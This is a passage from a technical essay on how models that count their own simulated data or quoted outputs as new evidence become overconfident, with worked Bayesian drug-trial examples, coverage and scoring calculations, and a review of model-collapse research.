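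These tests are old by the standards of the field and used deliberately artificial data, but they show that exact Bayesian updating keeps the mean stable and that a trained network does not necessarily do so. If the mean is not stable, a network that takes its own simulations as input can drift in a consistent direction as well as become overconfident.

### A frozen model and a best-guess model

So far, the model has updated after every simulated patient. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while many people ask it questions, and if its answers enter a training dataset at all, they enter together.

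Suppose that 90 users each ask the frozen model to predict one patient, and that it answers at random with its current probability of 0.70. The expected number of predicted improvements is again 63, so the successor's expected mean is still 0.70 after it counts all 90 answers. But the number of predicted improvements now varies much less than it should. Real patients' outcomes are correlated because they depend on the same unknown rate, so if the drug is better than expected, more of them will tend to improve. The model's answers are drawn independently at a fixed 0.70, and the variance of their total is 18.9, compared with 171.8 before. The successor therefore ends up close to 0.70 in every run, with a stated standard deviation of about 0.045. With an unlimited supply of these answers, it would become certain that the rate is exactly 0.70, even though the eight real patients support only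 a rough estimate.

Freezing does not have this effect if the model draws one rate from its posterior and uses it for all 90 patients. The simulated patients are then linked by a shared rate, as real patients are. The batch has the same distribution as one produced by updating after each patient, so the results of the previous sections still apply. The thousand-patient trial described earlier was simulated this way.

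A frozen model does not always preserve the mean. It does in the Beta example because the updated mean depends linearly on the number of improvements, so only the average number matters. It does not in the two-theory version of the drug example, with improvement rates of 60% and 30%. There, a model that is 80% confident the drug works predicts improvement with probability 54%. Each predicted improvement adds 0.69 to the log-odds and each predicted failure subtracts 0.56, for an average change of +0.117 per answer. A thousand separate answers add about 117, so the successor becomes practically certain that the drug works in almost every run, and the expected probability rises from 80% to nearly 100%. Neither theory predicts a rate of 54%, but 60% is much closer to it than 30%, so the batch looks like strong evidence for the drug.

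Counting a single answer would have left the expected probability at 80%. The bias appears because the model keeps answering at 54%, whereas if it had been updating, its prediction would have changed after each patient.

The mean shifts most directly when a model outputs only its most probable answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that a model that samples accurately from what it has learned stays calibrated, while one that always gives its top prediction may not. In the Beta example, improvement is more likely than failure, so the model predicts improvement for all 90 patients. The posterior becomes Beta(97, 3), with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The result is the same whether the model is frozen or updates as it goes, because each predicted improvement makes the next one more probable. In the two-theory example, each answer of "will improve" doubles the odds that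 the drug works, so ten of them raise the odds from 4:1 to 4,096:1.

The following table compares the three cases for the model that starts at Beta(7, 3) and counts 90 of its own predictions.

| How the model produces its predictions | Expected final mean | Spread of the final mean between runs | Standard deviation the model reports | Result if it continues forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, and updates after each | 0.70 | 0.131 | about 0.044 | Certainty at a random draw from Beta(7, 3) |
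| Samples each separately while frozen | 0.70 | 0.043 | about 0.045 | Certainty at 0.70 |
| Gives only the most probable answer | 0.97 | 0 | 0.017 | Certainty at 1 |

A model can also pick its most probable *theory* and sample individual outcomes from it. Shirvaikar and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly selects the best current model and draws an observation from it. In their example with two hypotheses, all runs begin with the same best model, but random draws lead some to switch to its rival. This is less extreme than giving the top answer every time, but it doesn't preserve the Bayesian probability on average either. If a world model is 80% confident that a drug works and simulates one patient on the assumption that it does, the patient improves with probability 60% instead of 54%. After the model counts that patient, its expected probability that the drug works rises to 81.2%.

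## How overconfident the model becomes

Counting the same data K times makes a model's standard error too small by a factor of √K. The estimate is no closer to the truth, so the model's intervals miss the true value more often than they should.

### Coverage after counting the data K times

Suppose a trial estimates the average fall in blood pressure with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and the model's prior is nearly flat. If the model counts the trial once, its 95% interval extends 1.96σ on either side of the estimate. Such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, a rate called their coverage.

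Counting the trial K times raises its likelihood to the power K, which divides the posterior variance by K. The interval now extends only 1.96σ/√K on either side, while the typical error is still σ. The coverage is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 1.96/√K of zero:

coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√K) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives 83% for K = 2, 67% for K = 4 and 46% for K = 10. K includes the original trial, so if the model counts a single quotation as a second trial, the share of intervals that miss the true value rises from 5% to 17%.

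Statisticians sometimes shrink a posterior in this way on purpose. *Approximate maximum likelihood estimation using data-cloning ABC* (2015) traces the idea to Robert in 1993 and the name, data cloning, to Lele and colleagues in 2007. Statisticians use it to find the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data are most probable, in models where a direct search is difficult. They combine K copies of the dataset and run an ordinary Bayesian computation on the result. As K grows, the prior loses its influence and the posterior mean approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate. The posterior variance is K times too small, so they multiply it by K.

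In the earlier example, six of eight patients improved. A hundred copies of their data give 600 improvements and 200 failures. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.749 and the standard deviation is 0.0153. Multiplying the standard deviation by √100 gives 0.153, the usual standard error for a rate of 0.75 estimated from eight patients. This correction is easy because the statistician chose K, the number of copies. A world model that has absorbed an unknown number of quotations would need a different K for every claim.

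Retellings are rarely exact copies, and coverage falls more slowly when they differ. Bara simulated reports that all drew on one evidence root, each with its own reading error. The root's error, the reading error and the prior all had a variance of 1. An aggregator that treated the reports as independent had 95% coverage with one report, 83% with four and 38% with 32. For 32 exact copies, the formula gives 27%. The reading errors partly average out over many reports, but the root's error does not. An aggregator that used the correct dependence between reports kept 95% coverage for every number of reports.

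### Coverage with simulated patients

The formula assumes that the estimate does not change. A model that counts its own simulated patients also changes its estimate, which adds a second error.

Suppose the model's Beta(7, 3) posterior for the improvement rate is right, so that across many drugs with the same trial result, the true rates follow this distribution, with a variance of 0.0191. The model then simulates 90 patients, updating after each one, and its final estimate varies between runs with a variance of 0.0172. Given the results from the eight real patients, the simulated results are independent of the true rate, so the difference between the final estimate and the true rate has a variance equal to the sum of the two, 0.0363. The typical distance between them is the square root of this, about 0.19.

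The model's reported standard deviation is about 0.044, so its 95% interval extends only 0.086 on either side of its estimate. This is 0.45 times the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, so the interval contains the true value with probability 2Φ(0.45) − 1, or about 35%.

If the generator is frozen, the variance of the final estimate is much lower, at 0.0019. The total variance is 0.0210, the typical distance is 0.145, and the interval extends 0.089 on either side. Coverage is about 46%, the same as for data counted ten times, because 90 answers drawn at a fixed 0.70 have almost the same effect as nine more copies of the information in Beta(7, 3).

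Both figures use a normal approximation. Exact Beta intervals still contain the true rate about 35% of the time for the model that updates as it goes and about 44% of the time for the frozen one. For a model that outputs only its most probable answer, the interval after 90 predicted improvements runs from about 0.93 to 0.99 and contains the true rate about 2% of the time.

A related problem arises when an analyst has only artificial versions of confidential records and treats them as real. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere and colleagues, 2023) examines this case. If the generator learned from n real records and produced m artificial ones, the analyst should multiply the usual standard error by √(1 + m/n), a correction that Raab and colleagues proposed in 2016. When m equals n, the factor is √2, so uncorrected 95% intervals have 83% coverage, the same as when data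 are counted twice. A significance test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then has an actual rate of 17%. With nine artificial records for every real one, the actual rate is 54%.

Decruyenaere and colleagues call this correction a minimum. It assumes that the errors shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the size of the original sample. In their simulations of a small clinical dataset, deep generative models did not satisfy this assumption, and false positives remained too common even after the correction. A world model that runs on a neural network could have the same problem, and the figures for the Beta example would then be too favourable.

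### Certainty that is right 68% of the time

If the correct posterior probability of working is 80% for each of many drugs, a model that keeps counting quotations of its own answer as new evidence becomes certain that all of them work, but only about 80% of them do.

By the result of Doob's that Fong and colleagues use, a model that keeps counting its own simulated patients instead settles on "works" for 80% of the drugs and "does not work" for the other 20%. Which drugs end up in which group has nothing to do with which ones really work. The model is right when the drug works and it settled on "works", with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or when both are negative, with probability 0.2 × 0.2:

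0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The model is now certain about every drug but wrong about 32% of them. Guessing "works" every time would give the wrong answer for only 20%.

Scoring rules express such losses as a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The logarithmic score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The table gives the average scores for drugs of which 80% work.

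| What the model has counted | Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial once | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| The trial and one quotation | 94% | 0.180 | 0.62 |
| The trial and two quotations | 98.5% | 0.194 | 0.85 |
| The trial and endless quotations | 100% | 0.200 | infinite |
| The trial and endless simulated patients | 100% or 0% | 0.320 | infinite |
| Nothing (always answers 50%) | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

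Two quotations are enough to give the model a worse logarithmic score than a model without the trial data. Each further quotation adds about 0.28 to the average penalty, because it adds 1.39 to the penalty for the 20% of drugs that fail. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one error to 1, but the model that learns from its own simulations still ends with a worse Brier score than one that always predicts 50%.

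The same problem affects estimates of a quantity. In Bara's simulation, the average logarithmic score (lower is better) of the aggregator that assumed the reports were independent rose from 1.22 with one report to 7.27 with 32. The score of the aggregator with the correct dependence fell slightly, to 1.08.

Stating a probability q when the correct one is p increases the expected Brier loss by (q − p)². For the drug with one quotation, the increase is 0.141², or 0.02. Excessive caution also increases Brier loss. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a loss of 0.044 when two language models followed an instruction to count each source once, although the errors in the reports were independent.

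### Errors become harder to correct

If a model holds the correct odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the drug, one contrary trial of equal strength returns it to even odds. A model that has counted the first trial three times is at 64 to 1, and it takes three contrary trials to bring it back to even odds. By then the correct odds are 16 to 1 against the drug, because the evidence is one positive trial and three negative ones.

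In general, a claim counted K times takes K refutations of equal strength to cancel. At a probability of exactly 100%, no finite number of refutations is enough, because dividing infinite odds by any finite factor leaves them infinite.

Simulated patients slow learning in a similar way. After counting 90 of them as data, the Beta(7, 3) model needs 100 real patients, instead of 10, to move its estimate halfway towards the rate in a new sample.

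New trials do not solve the problem if the groups running them make the same mistake. For example, ten research groups might study the drug in turn, starting from even odds. Each runs one trial, reads the odds published by all the earlier groups, and treats every published figure as independent evidence. The first trial is a false positive, so the first group publishes odds of 4 to 1 in favour. The second group's trial is negative, so it multiplies its own ratio of 1/4 by the published 4 and publishes even odds. The third group's trial is also negative. It multiplies its 1/4 by the first group's 4 and the second group's 1, and again publishes even odds.

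Every later group does the same. After one positive trial and nine negative ones, the tenth group still publishes 50%, although the correct odds are 65,536 to 1 against the drug. Each later group counted the first, positive result again, and it cancelled that group's own negative result. These groups are undecided and would stay undecided however many negative trials followed, so they don't look overconfident.

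### Why an ordinary test can miss the fault

The natural way to detect overconfidence is a calibration test on data held out of training. The developers collect the claims to which the model gave a probability of 94% and check what fraction are true. The test works only if the answers come from a source other than the model.

Suppose the developers test the model against recent review articles, some of which repeat what the model said. Of the drugs to which the model gives a 94% probability of working, 80% work. For a share c of these drugs, the review's verdict is "works" only because the model favoured the drug. For the rest, the verdict is correct. The proportion recorded as working is then 0.8 × (1 − c) + c. If c is 71%, this equals 94%, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. If c is higher, the model appears too cautious, and developers who trust the test might make it more confident.

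Simulated data in the test set hide the fault more gradually. Any model is well calibrated on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, however wrong those predictions are. If the true rate is 0.70 in the run where the model's estimate drifted to 0.83, a test on real held-out patients shows a gap of 13 percentage points. If half of the held-out patients are the model's own simulations, 76.5% improve and the gap falls to 6.5 points. If all of them are simulated, the gap disappears. Decruyenaere and colleagues cite a general form of this point from Wilde and colleagues (2021), who argue that conclusions from synthetic data treated as real describe the process that generated the data, not the world.

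The contamination is hard to detect because the test set and the training set can both contain documents based on the same earlier answer from the model. Removing every test document from the training data does not help if a different document based on that answer remains. To test the model, developers need outcomes it could not have influenced, such as the results of patients treated after the model gave its answer, recorded by people who did not consult it.

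Even a clean test can miss overconfidence if it scores only predictions about single cases. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) have the same mean, so a model with either posterior gives the next patient a 70% chance of improving, and that prediction is equally well calibrated for both. The models differ in their predictions for groups of patients who all take the same drug. For the next 100 patients, both predict a mean of 70 improvements, but the standard deviation is 14.5 for the first model and 6.4 for the second. If only 50 improve, the result is unremarkable under the first model but more than three standard deviations below the mean under the second. To detect this kind of overconfidence, developers have to score joint predictions about many related cases, or intervals for the underlying rate.

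Checking a model against its own training data is a weaker test still. In a posterior predictive check, a statistician simulates datasets from the fitted model and looks for features of the real data that the simulations rarely reproduce. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, describe these checks as generally conservative, with p-values that cluster near 0.5. A model fitted to duplicated data can pass easily, because extra copies of the eight patients pull its estimate towards the observed rate of 0.75, so it fits the original data slightly better than before.

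### The dispute over posterior Bayes factors

Statisticians have argued since 1991 about Murray Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor, which critics say uses the data twice. The standard Bayes factor compares two models by dividing the probability that one assigned to the data by the probability that the other assigned. If a model has an unknown parameter, its probability for the data is an average over the prior for that parameter. Aitkin proposed averaging over the posterior instead.

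Aitkin's method multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of the data before averaging, although the posterior already contains that likelihood. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau write the result as m(x, x)/m(x), where m(x) is the probability of the data under the model's prior and m(x, x) is the probability of seeing the same data twice. The ratio is the probability the model would assign to an exact repetition of the data after learning from them once.

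In Bayesian Spectacles' *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, Wagenmakers and Gronau apply the posterior Bayes factor to a general law such as "all ravens are black". The rival model allows any proportion of black ravens and treats all proportions as equally likely beforehand. After n ravens, all black, the standard Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1, which grows without limit. The posterior Bayes factor is (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which never reaches 2. Starting from even odds, then, no number of black ravens could raise the probability of the law above two-thirds.

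In this case, using the data twice makes the conclusion too weak. The flexible model was fitted to the same ravens it then has to predict, so its proportion is already nearly 1 and it predicts almost as well as the law. Counting a report in favour of the law twice would instead strengthen the case for the law, so the effect of double use depends on where the second use enters.

Aitkin was responding to a real weakness in the standard method. In *Comments on the review of Statistical Inference*, Aitkin (2012) points out that the average over the prior tends to zero as the prior becomes more diffuse, whatever the data. A Bayes factor can then favour the hypothesis that a drug has exactly no effect, even when zero lies well outside the interval that the same data give for the effect. He also cites a set of 82 observations of galaxies, for which six groups of Bayesians produced seven different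 posteriors for the number of clusters. One posterior gave a probability of 0.999 to three clusters, while others were spread over as many as 13. In *Reflections on Murray Aitkin’s contributions to nonparametric mixture models and Bayes factors*, Agresti, Bartolucci and Mira (2022) consider his method a reasonable answer to the problem with diffuse priors.

Gelman and his co-authors reject the method, arguing that no joint probability distribution over both models' parameters and the data would yield Aitkin's comparison, so Bayes' rule does not justify it. Using the data twice, which they call "a rather vague concept", is not their main objection. Aitkin replies that a joint distribution over both models' parameters is artificial, since the two models cannot both be true.

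He also argues that the standard method is open to the same charge of using the data twice. As Agresti and colleagues report, the ordinary Bayes factor for certain nested hypotheses equals the posterior mean of a likelihood ratio, and the data appear twice in that formula too. This is correct, but the flexible model's likelihood appears once in the posterior and once in the denominator of the ratio, so the two cancel and leave the ordinary Bayes factor. The number of times the data appear in a formula is therefore a poor test of double-counting. When a model counts a quotation of a trial as a second trial, it multiplies by the trial's likelihood again, and nothing cancels the extra factor.

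## What happens over many rounds of retraining

Developers repeatedly train new models on newly collected data, so one model's output can influence many generations of later models. The best-studied result is *model collapse*, the gradual degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. It is closely related to what happens when a Bayesian model counts its own simulations as data. Most studies of collapse measure the quality or variety of the generated output, and few measure confidence.

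### A fitted estimate instead of a posterior

Most of the theory of model collapse concerns models that keep a single best estimate instead of a posterior. In the earlier example, where six of eight patients improved, such a model fits an improvement rate of 0.75 and simulates eight new patients at that rate. The next model is fitted only to the simulated patients, and its rate might be 5/8 or 7/8. If all eight simulated patients improve in any round, the fitted rate becomes 1 and every patient simulated after that improves too. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that every run of this process ends at 0 or 1. The probability of ending at 1 equals the starting rate, here 0.75.

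When a Bayesian model keeps counting its own simulated patients as evidence, its posterior concentrates on a single rate between 0 and 1, as in Pólya's urn, but it still predicts differences between patients. This outcome differs from model collapse, in which the model also loses those differences.

A fitted estimate does not include a measure of its own uncertainty. Double-counting shows up in such a model only when someone calculates a standard error from the number of training items. Someone applying the theory of model collapse can therefore conclude that a model is stable when a Bayesian would find it seriously overconfident.

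### The Gaussian example, generation by generation

Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg between patients. The first model fits a normal distribution to 100 real patients, using their average and their variance around that average. Its estimated mean is typically off by 10/√100, or 1 mmHg. Its fitted variance is 99 on average instead of 100, because patients in a sample lie slightly closer to the sample average than to the true average.

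The second model trains on 100 patients simulated by the first. Its mean gains another random error of about 1 mmHg, and the expected variance falls by another 1%, to 98. No later model trains on the real patients, so nothing corrects these errors. By the hundredth model, the expected variance has fallen to 37 and the estimated mean is typically 8 mmHg from the true mean.

By the law of total variance, the expected variance within the model and the variance of its mean between runs add up to the original 100 in every generation. In the limit, all the variance is between runs, so all simulated patients within a run have the same value. That value varies between runs as much as real patients' values vary.

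In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proves a general version of this result for an idealised model that fits its data exactly. Without fresh data, the model's distribution shrinks to a single random point. It follows from his proof that this point is distributed like one draw from the original source, so a loop that started with data from 100 patients ends with about as much information as one patient provides.

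### When synthetic data replace real data

Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known with papers in 2023 and 2024. In their basic design, each model trains only on samples from the previous model, with the same number of samples each round. Suresh and colleagues report that Shumailov's group demonstrated collapse in mixtures of Gaussians, variational autoencoders (neural networks that learn to generate data such as images) and language models.

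Correcting the 1% bias in each generation does not prevent the loss of variance. The average variance across runs stays at 100, but only because a few runs have enormous variances, and in almost every run the variance still goes to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves for a Gaussian with a known mean that the probability that the fitted variance is close to zero approaches 100%, while its expected squared error grows without limit.

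Xu and colleagues treat retraining as a random walk, in which each generation takes a step away from the previous estimate. Larger samples make the steps smaller. If the models know the standard deviation of 10 mmHg and estimate only the mean, the variance of the final estimate is

100 × (1/100 + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of simulated patients in successive generations. With 100 patients each time, the sum grows forever. It also does so if the numbers rise steadily as 100, 200, 300, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. If they double to 200, 400, 800 and so on, the variance never exceeds 2, and the typical error stays below 1.5 mmHg. For a broad class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the sample size has to grow faster than linearly, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

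Doubling the simulated dataset each round worsens overconfidence in a model that counts simulated patients as real. The tenth simulated dataset contains 102,400 patients. A model that treated them as real would calculate a standard error of 0.03 mmHg, although its actual error is typically about 1.4 mmHg. The larger samples preserve what the first model learned from 100 patients but add no new information.

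Suresh and colleagues also bound the speed of collapse in the Gaussian case. They prove that the probability of a standard deviation above ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4n − 1)), where σ₀ is the initial standard deviation and n is the sample size. With 100 patients per generation, it takes about 2,100 generations before this bound guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen from 10 mmHg to below 1. That number grows roughly in proportion to n, so total collapse could take very long with the datasets that developers use. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had put the expected time to total collapse between the order of n and the order of n², with experiments closer to n.

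Rare items disappear much earlier. Suresh and colleagues show that a word occurring λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For ten generations, this lower bound is 63% for a word that occurs ten times, but only 10% for a word that occurs once. The 10% bound would also apply to a side effect that appears in a single case report.

### When synthetic data accumulate beside real data

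Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a design in which each generation adds synthetic data to everything collected before. As Xu and colleagues describe the result, accumulation limits the test error in linear regression, and Dey and Donoho extended this to a wider family of statistical models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulation avoided collapse in experiments with several kinds of deep generative models. Scientist AI's enlarged datasets would follow the same pattern.

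In the drug example, suppose each model adds 100 simulated patients to the pool. The first simulated batch makes up half of the pool, so half of its sampling error enters the next estimate and adds 1/4 to the variance. The next batch is a third of the pool and adds 1/9. The total variance approaches 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so the typical error levels off at 1.28 mmHg.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that when simulated data accumulate and no new real data are added, the expected squared error stays between one and two times that of the original real sample. On average, the estimate is therefore never better than it was with the real patients alone. The error comes close to the upper limit when a large initial sample grows by one simulated patient at a time, as in Pólya's urn. It then consists of the sampling error of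 the real data and an almost equal random error added by the simulations.

A learner that uses the size of the whole pool as its sample size is still badly overconfident. After 99 simulated batches, the pool holds 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are real. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.10 mmHg, but the estimated mean is typically off by 1.28 mmHg, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 12% of the time. The 10,000 patients give an estimate of the mean about as precise as 61 real patients would.

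Whether accumulation solves the problem therefore depends on the definition of collapse. If collapse means that the error grows without limit, accumulation prevents it. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a significantly larger error than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. The drug example counts as collapse under this definition, because 10,000 real patients would have reduced the typical error to 0.10 mmHg. This definition is more useful for a world model that bases its confidence on the amount of data it was trained on.

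### When fresh real data arrive in every round

In Borkar's model, any constant supply of new observations, however small, prevents total collapse. In the long run, the generated data are then right on average but noisier than data from the real source, an outcome he calls "degeneration".

Turgeman and Tirer give a condition for the estimate to converge to the truth even when the model cannot tell real from synthetic items. For each round, the real share of the new batch is multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. The estimate converges exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed real share satisfies the condition. With batches of equal size, the real share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough. A share proportional to 1/ln t in round t satisfies the condition, but one proportional to 1/√t shrinks too fast.

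The speed of convergence depends on whether most items in each batch are synthetic. If less than half are, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with real data. If the synthetic share α is more than half, the squared error falls only in proportion to 1/N^(2(1−α)). Halving the error takes a pool 32 times as large when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as large when 99% is.

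The table applies these results to the drug example. It describes the hundredth model in each case, with batches of 100 patients. The last column shows what the model would output if it counted all its training data as real.

| Training data of the hundredth model | Real patients included | Typical error (mmHg) | Number of real patients that would be as accurate | Reported standard error (mmHg) |
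|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients simulated by the previous model | 0 | 8.0 | 1 to 2 | about 0.4 |
| 10,000 patients, all simulated after the first batch | 100 | 1.28 | 61 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 patients, with each later batch 10% real | 1,090 | 0.88 | about 130 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 patients, with each later batch 50% real | 5,050 | 0.24 | about 1,800 | 0.10 |

In the third case, a model that could pick out its 1,090 real patients and discard the rest would reduce its typical error from 0.88 to 0.30 mmHg. As the pool grows, the gain from identifying synthetic items keeps increasing if they are a majority but levels off if they are a minority. In simulations with a pool of a million items, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, Turgeman and Tirer found that perfect detection would multiply the effective number of real samples by about a thousand.

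They also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When all the added images were synthetic, image quality never rose above its initial level, but it did not deteriorate without limit. With any fixed share of real images, quality stayed above that level. When the real share was small, however, quality eventually stopped improving, whereas the Gaussian theory predicts slow but endless improvement.

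*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's performance from improving. This need not contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose generator improves as the pool grows. If a fixed share of the data instead came from an old model with a constant error, that error would remain in the average however large the dataset became. A generator with a systematic fault can also do lasting damage. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive a fixed share of unlabelled fresh data in every round, and finds that one approximation error, truncation, is enough to move them progressively away from the real distribution.

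### Calibration of language models trained on their own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured calibration directly in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its answers. They repeated this for five rounds, using the same questions and the latest model each time. After each round, they tested the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

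The original model was already very overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96% but got only 57% of them right. Almost any change that lowered these probabilities would therefore have seemed to improve its calibration. To avoid this, Sumit and colleagues rescaled the original model's probabilities to match its accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to the later models.

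Overall accuracy barely changed over the five rounds, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, so testing it alone would have missed most of the decline in reliability. Average confidence ended up 4.9 percentage points above accuracy, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 87% to 80%.

The effect is much weaker than in the Bayesian examples because a language model learns how often answers occur in its training text. If 80% of its sampled answers are that the drug works, and it then trains on many of these samples, it learns to keep giving that answer 80% of the time. Sumit and colleagues show that the expected training update is exactly zero when a model learns from unaltered samples of its own output. This resembles the martingale property of Bayesian simulation, though here neither the average answer nor the confidence moves systematically.

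Their training loop departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice and by generating answers with a common setting that excludes the least likely words. Under this standard procedure, the model's entropy, which indicates how uncertain it is while it writes, fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds, mostly because of the repetition. When they trained on each answer once and sampled without exclusions, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 and then 0.296.

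They ran this last version only once, and it did not stay calibrated on the multiple-choice questions either, ending 7.3 points underconfident. Replacing half of each round's answers with correct reference answers is a standard defence against collapse, but it damaged calibration, leaving the model 19 points underconfident.

Sumit and colleagues could correct most of these shifts by rescaling the model's probabilities after every round, without knowing the right answers. They chose the scale so that the model's average uncertainty on the test questions matched that of the rescaled original. A single scale works if confidence has risen by a similar amount everywhere, so it would not repair a world model that had counted one trial ten times and another only once.

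The experiment is limited evidence about double-counting because it compared training methods on only one small model, and the training data were plain answers to trivia questions rather than texts that quote an earlier model's probability. Huang and colleagues' experiment with relayed scores, described earlier, is closer to that case.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found growing overconfidence, but mostly without retraining. They asked two models, Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of similar size, to criticise and revise their own answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. The gap between confidence and accuracy tended to grow with each revision. The models' weights stayed fixed during these revisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about retraining a model on its own output.

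The replacement design has severely degraded models trained on medical text. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on clinical notes, then trained each new generation only on notes written by the previous one. They started every generation from the same base model, so the deterioration came from the data. In one test with 790 hospital notes, the models' perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787 in four generations. A perplexity of 17 means a model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words.

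Over the same generations, the models became more confident in their own synthetic text. In radiology reports, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation, and across the study the rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Perplexity and false reassurance don't measure calibration, but He et al. point out that the models would appear to be improving if they were tested on text like their own.

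### Filtering by an outside verifier

Developers can also add new information to the loop by checking synthetic data before training on it, much as the chemist did by testing the model's candidate compounds.

Suppose the model is 80% confident that the drug works and writes 1,000 short verdicts, 800 positive and 200 negative. A verifier has run an independent trial with a positive result and a likelihood ratio of 4. It keeps each positive verdict with probability 0.8 and each negative one with probability 0.2, which leaves 640 positive and 40 negative verdicts. The positive share is now 94%, the correct posterior after two independent trials. A successor that learns this share has learned the result of the second trial without seeing it. The 680 surviving verdicts together contain the evidence of only one new trial, so it would be wrong to count them as 680 trials.

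If the verifier relies on the same trial as the model, the filter counts that trial twice. The share still rises to 94%, but the correct probability remains 80%. Sumit and colleagues tested a simple version of this by keeping the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. After five rounds, the model was 4.6 points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half of the answers was almost perfectly calibrated. This was a single run, but overconfidence is what one would expect when the filter has no information of its own. Their paper cites a proof by Fu and colleagues that filtering by a model's internal confidence can prevent collapse, which again shows that avoiding collapse and staying calibrated are separate goals.

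Retraining can count even an independent verifier's evidence too often. If 94% of the next model's verdicts are positive and the verifier filters them using the same trial, the positive share rises to 98.5%. It keeps rising in later rounds, even if the trial was a false positive. A fallible verifier therefore needs new test results each round, though repeating the same check would do no harm if the verifier were always right. According to a summary by Sumit and colleagues, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) similarly finds that an outside verifier brings early gains that later level off or reverse unless it is perfectly reliable.

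Filtering seems to work best alongside real data. A study by He and colleagues found that generating more synthetic notes did not prevent collapse, but mixing in real notes and filtering the synthetic ones for quality preserved the variety of the output. A world model's dataset should also include the verifier's result as a separate observation, so that a successor model can count it once instead of inferring it from the texts that passed the filter.

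## Subtracting shared evidence when its path is known

If a reasoner knows which evidence two beliefs share, it can combine them exactly by multiplying them and dividing once by the belief that the shared evidence supports on its own.

### The division rule

Suppose one source bases its belief about θ on data A and another on data B, and some of the data are in both. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, give the rule for combining the two beliefs:

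P(θ | A ∪ B) ∝ P(θ | A) × P(θ | B) / P(θ | A ∩ B)

The symbol ∝ means that the result must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator contains the prior and the shared data twice, and dividing by the denominator removes one copy of each. The rule is exact if the unshared parts of A and B are conditionally independent given θ and the shared data.

On the log-odds scale, the rule becomes a + b − c, where a and b are the two sources' log-odds and c is the log-odds given the shared data alone. If the prior is even, c is the shared evidence.

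In the drug example, the model has one positive trial and publishes odds of 4 to 1. An author starts from those odds, adds an independent trial with a likelihood ratio of 4, and reports 16 to 1. The model's successor still has the first trial, so a is 1.39, b is 2.77 and c is 1.39. Adding a and b gives 4.16, or odds of 64 to 1. Subtracting c gives 2.77, or 16 to 1, the correct odds for two trials.

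Here the successor could have adopted the author's figure, but not if it also had a third trial, unknown to the author. Its own odds would then be 16 to 1, and the rule would give 2.77 + 2.77 − 1.39 = 4.16, which corresponds to the correct odds of 64 to 1 for three trials.

With an uneven prior, c has to include the prior as well as the shared trial. If the drug's prior odds are 1 to 9, the model publishes odds of 4 to 9 and the author reports 16 to 9, or 64%. Multiplying the two and dividing by the shared 4 to 9 recovers the author's 16 to 9. Dividing only by the trial's ratio of 4 would give 16 to 81, or 16%, because the prior would still count twice. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes the same problem in tracking systems that start from a common prior, and shows that multiplying their estimates makes the result too confident, while dividing once by the prior gives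 the exact result.

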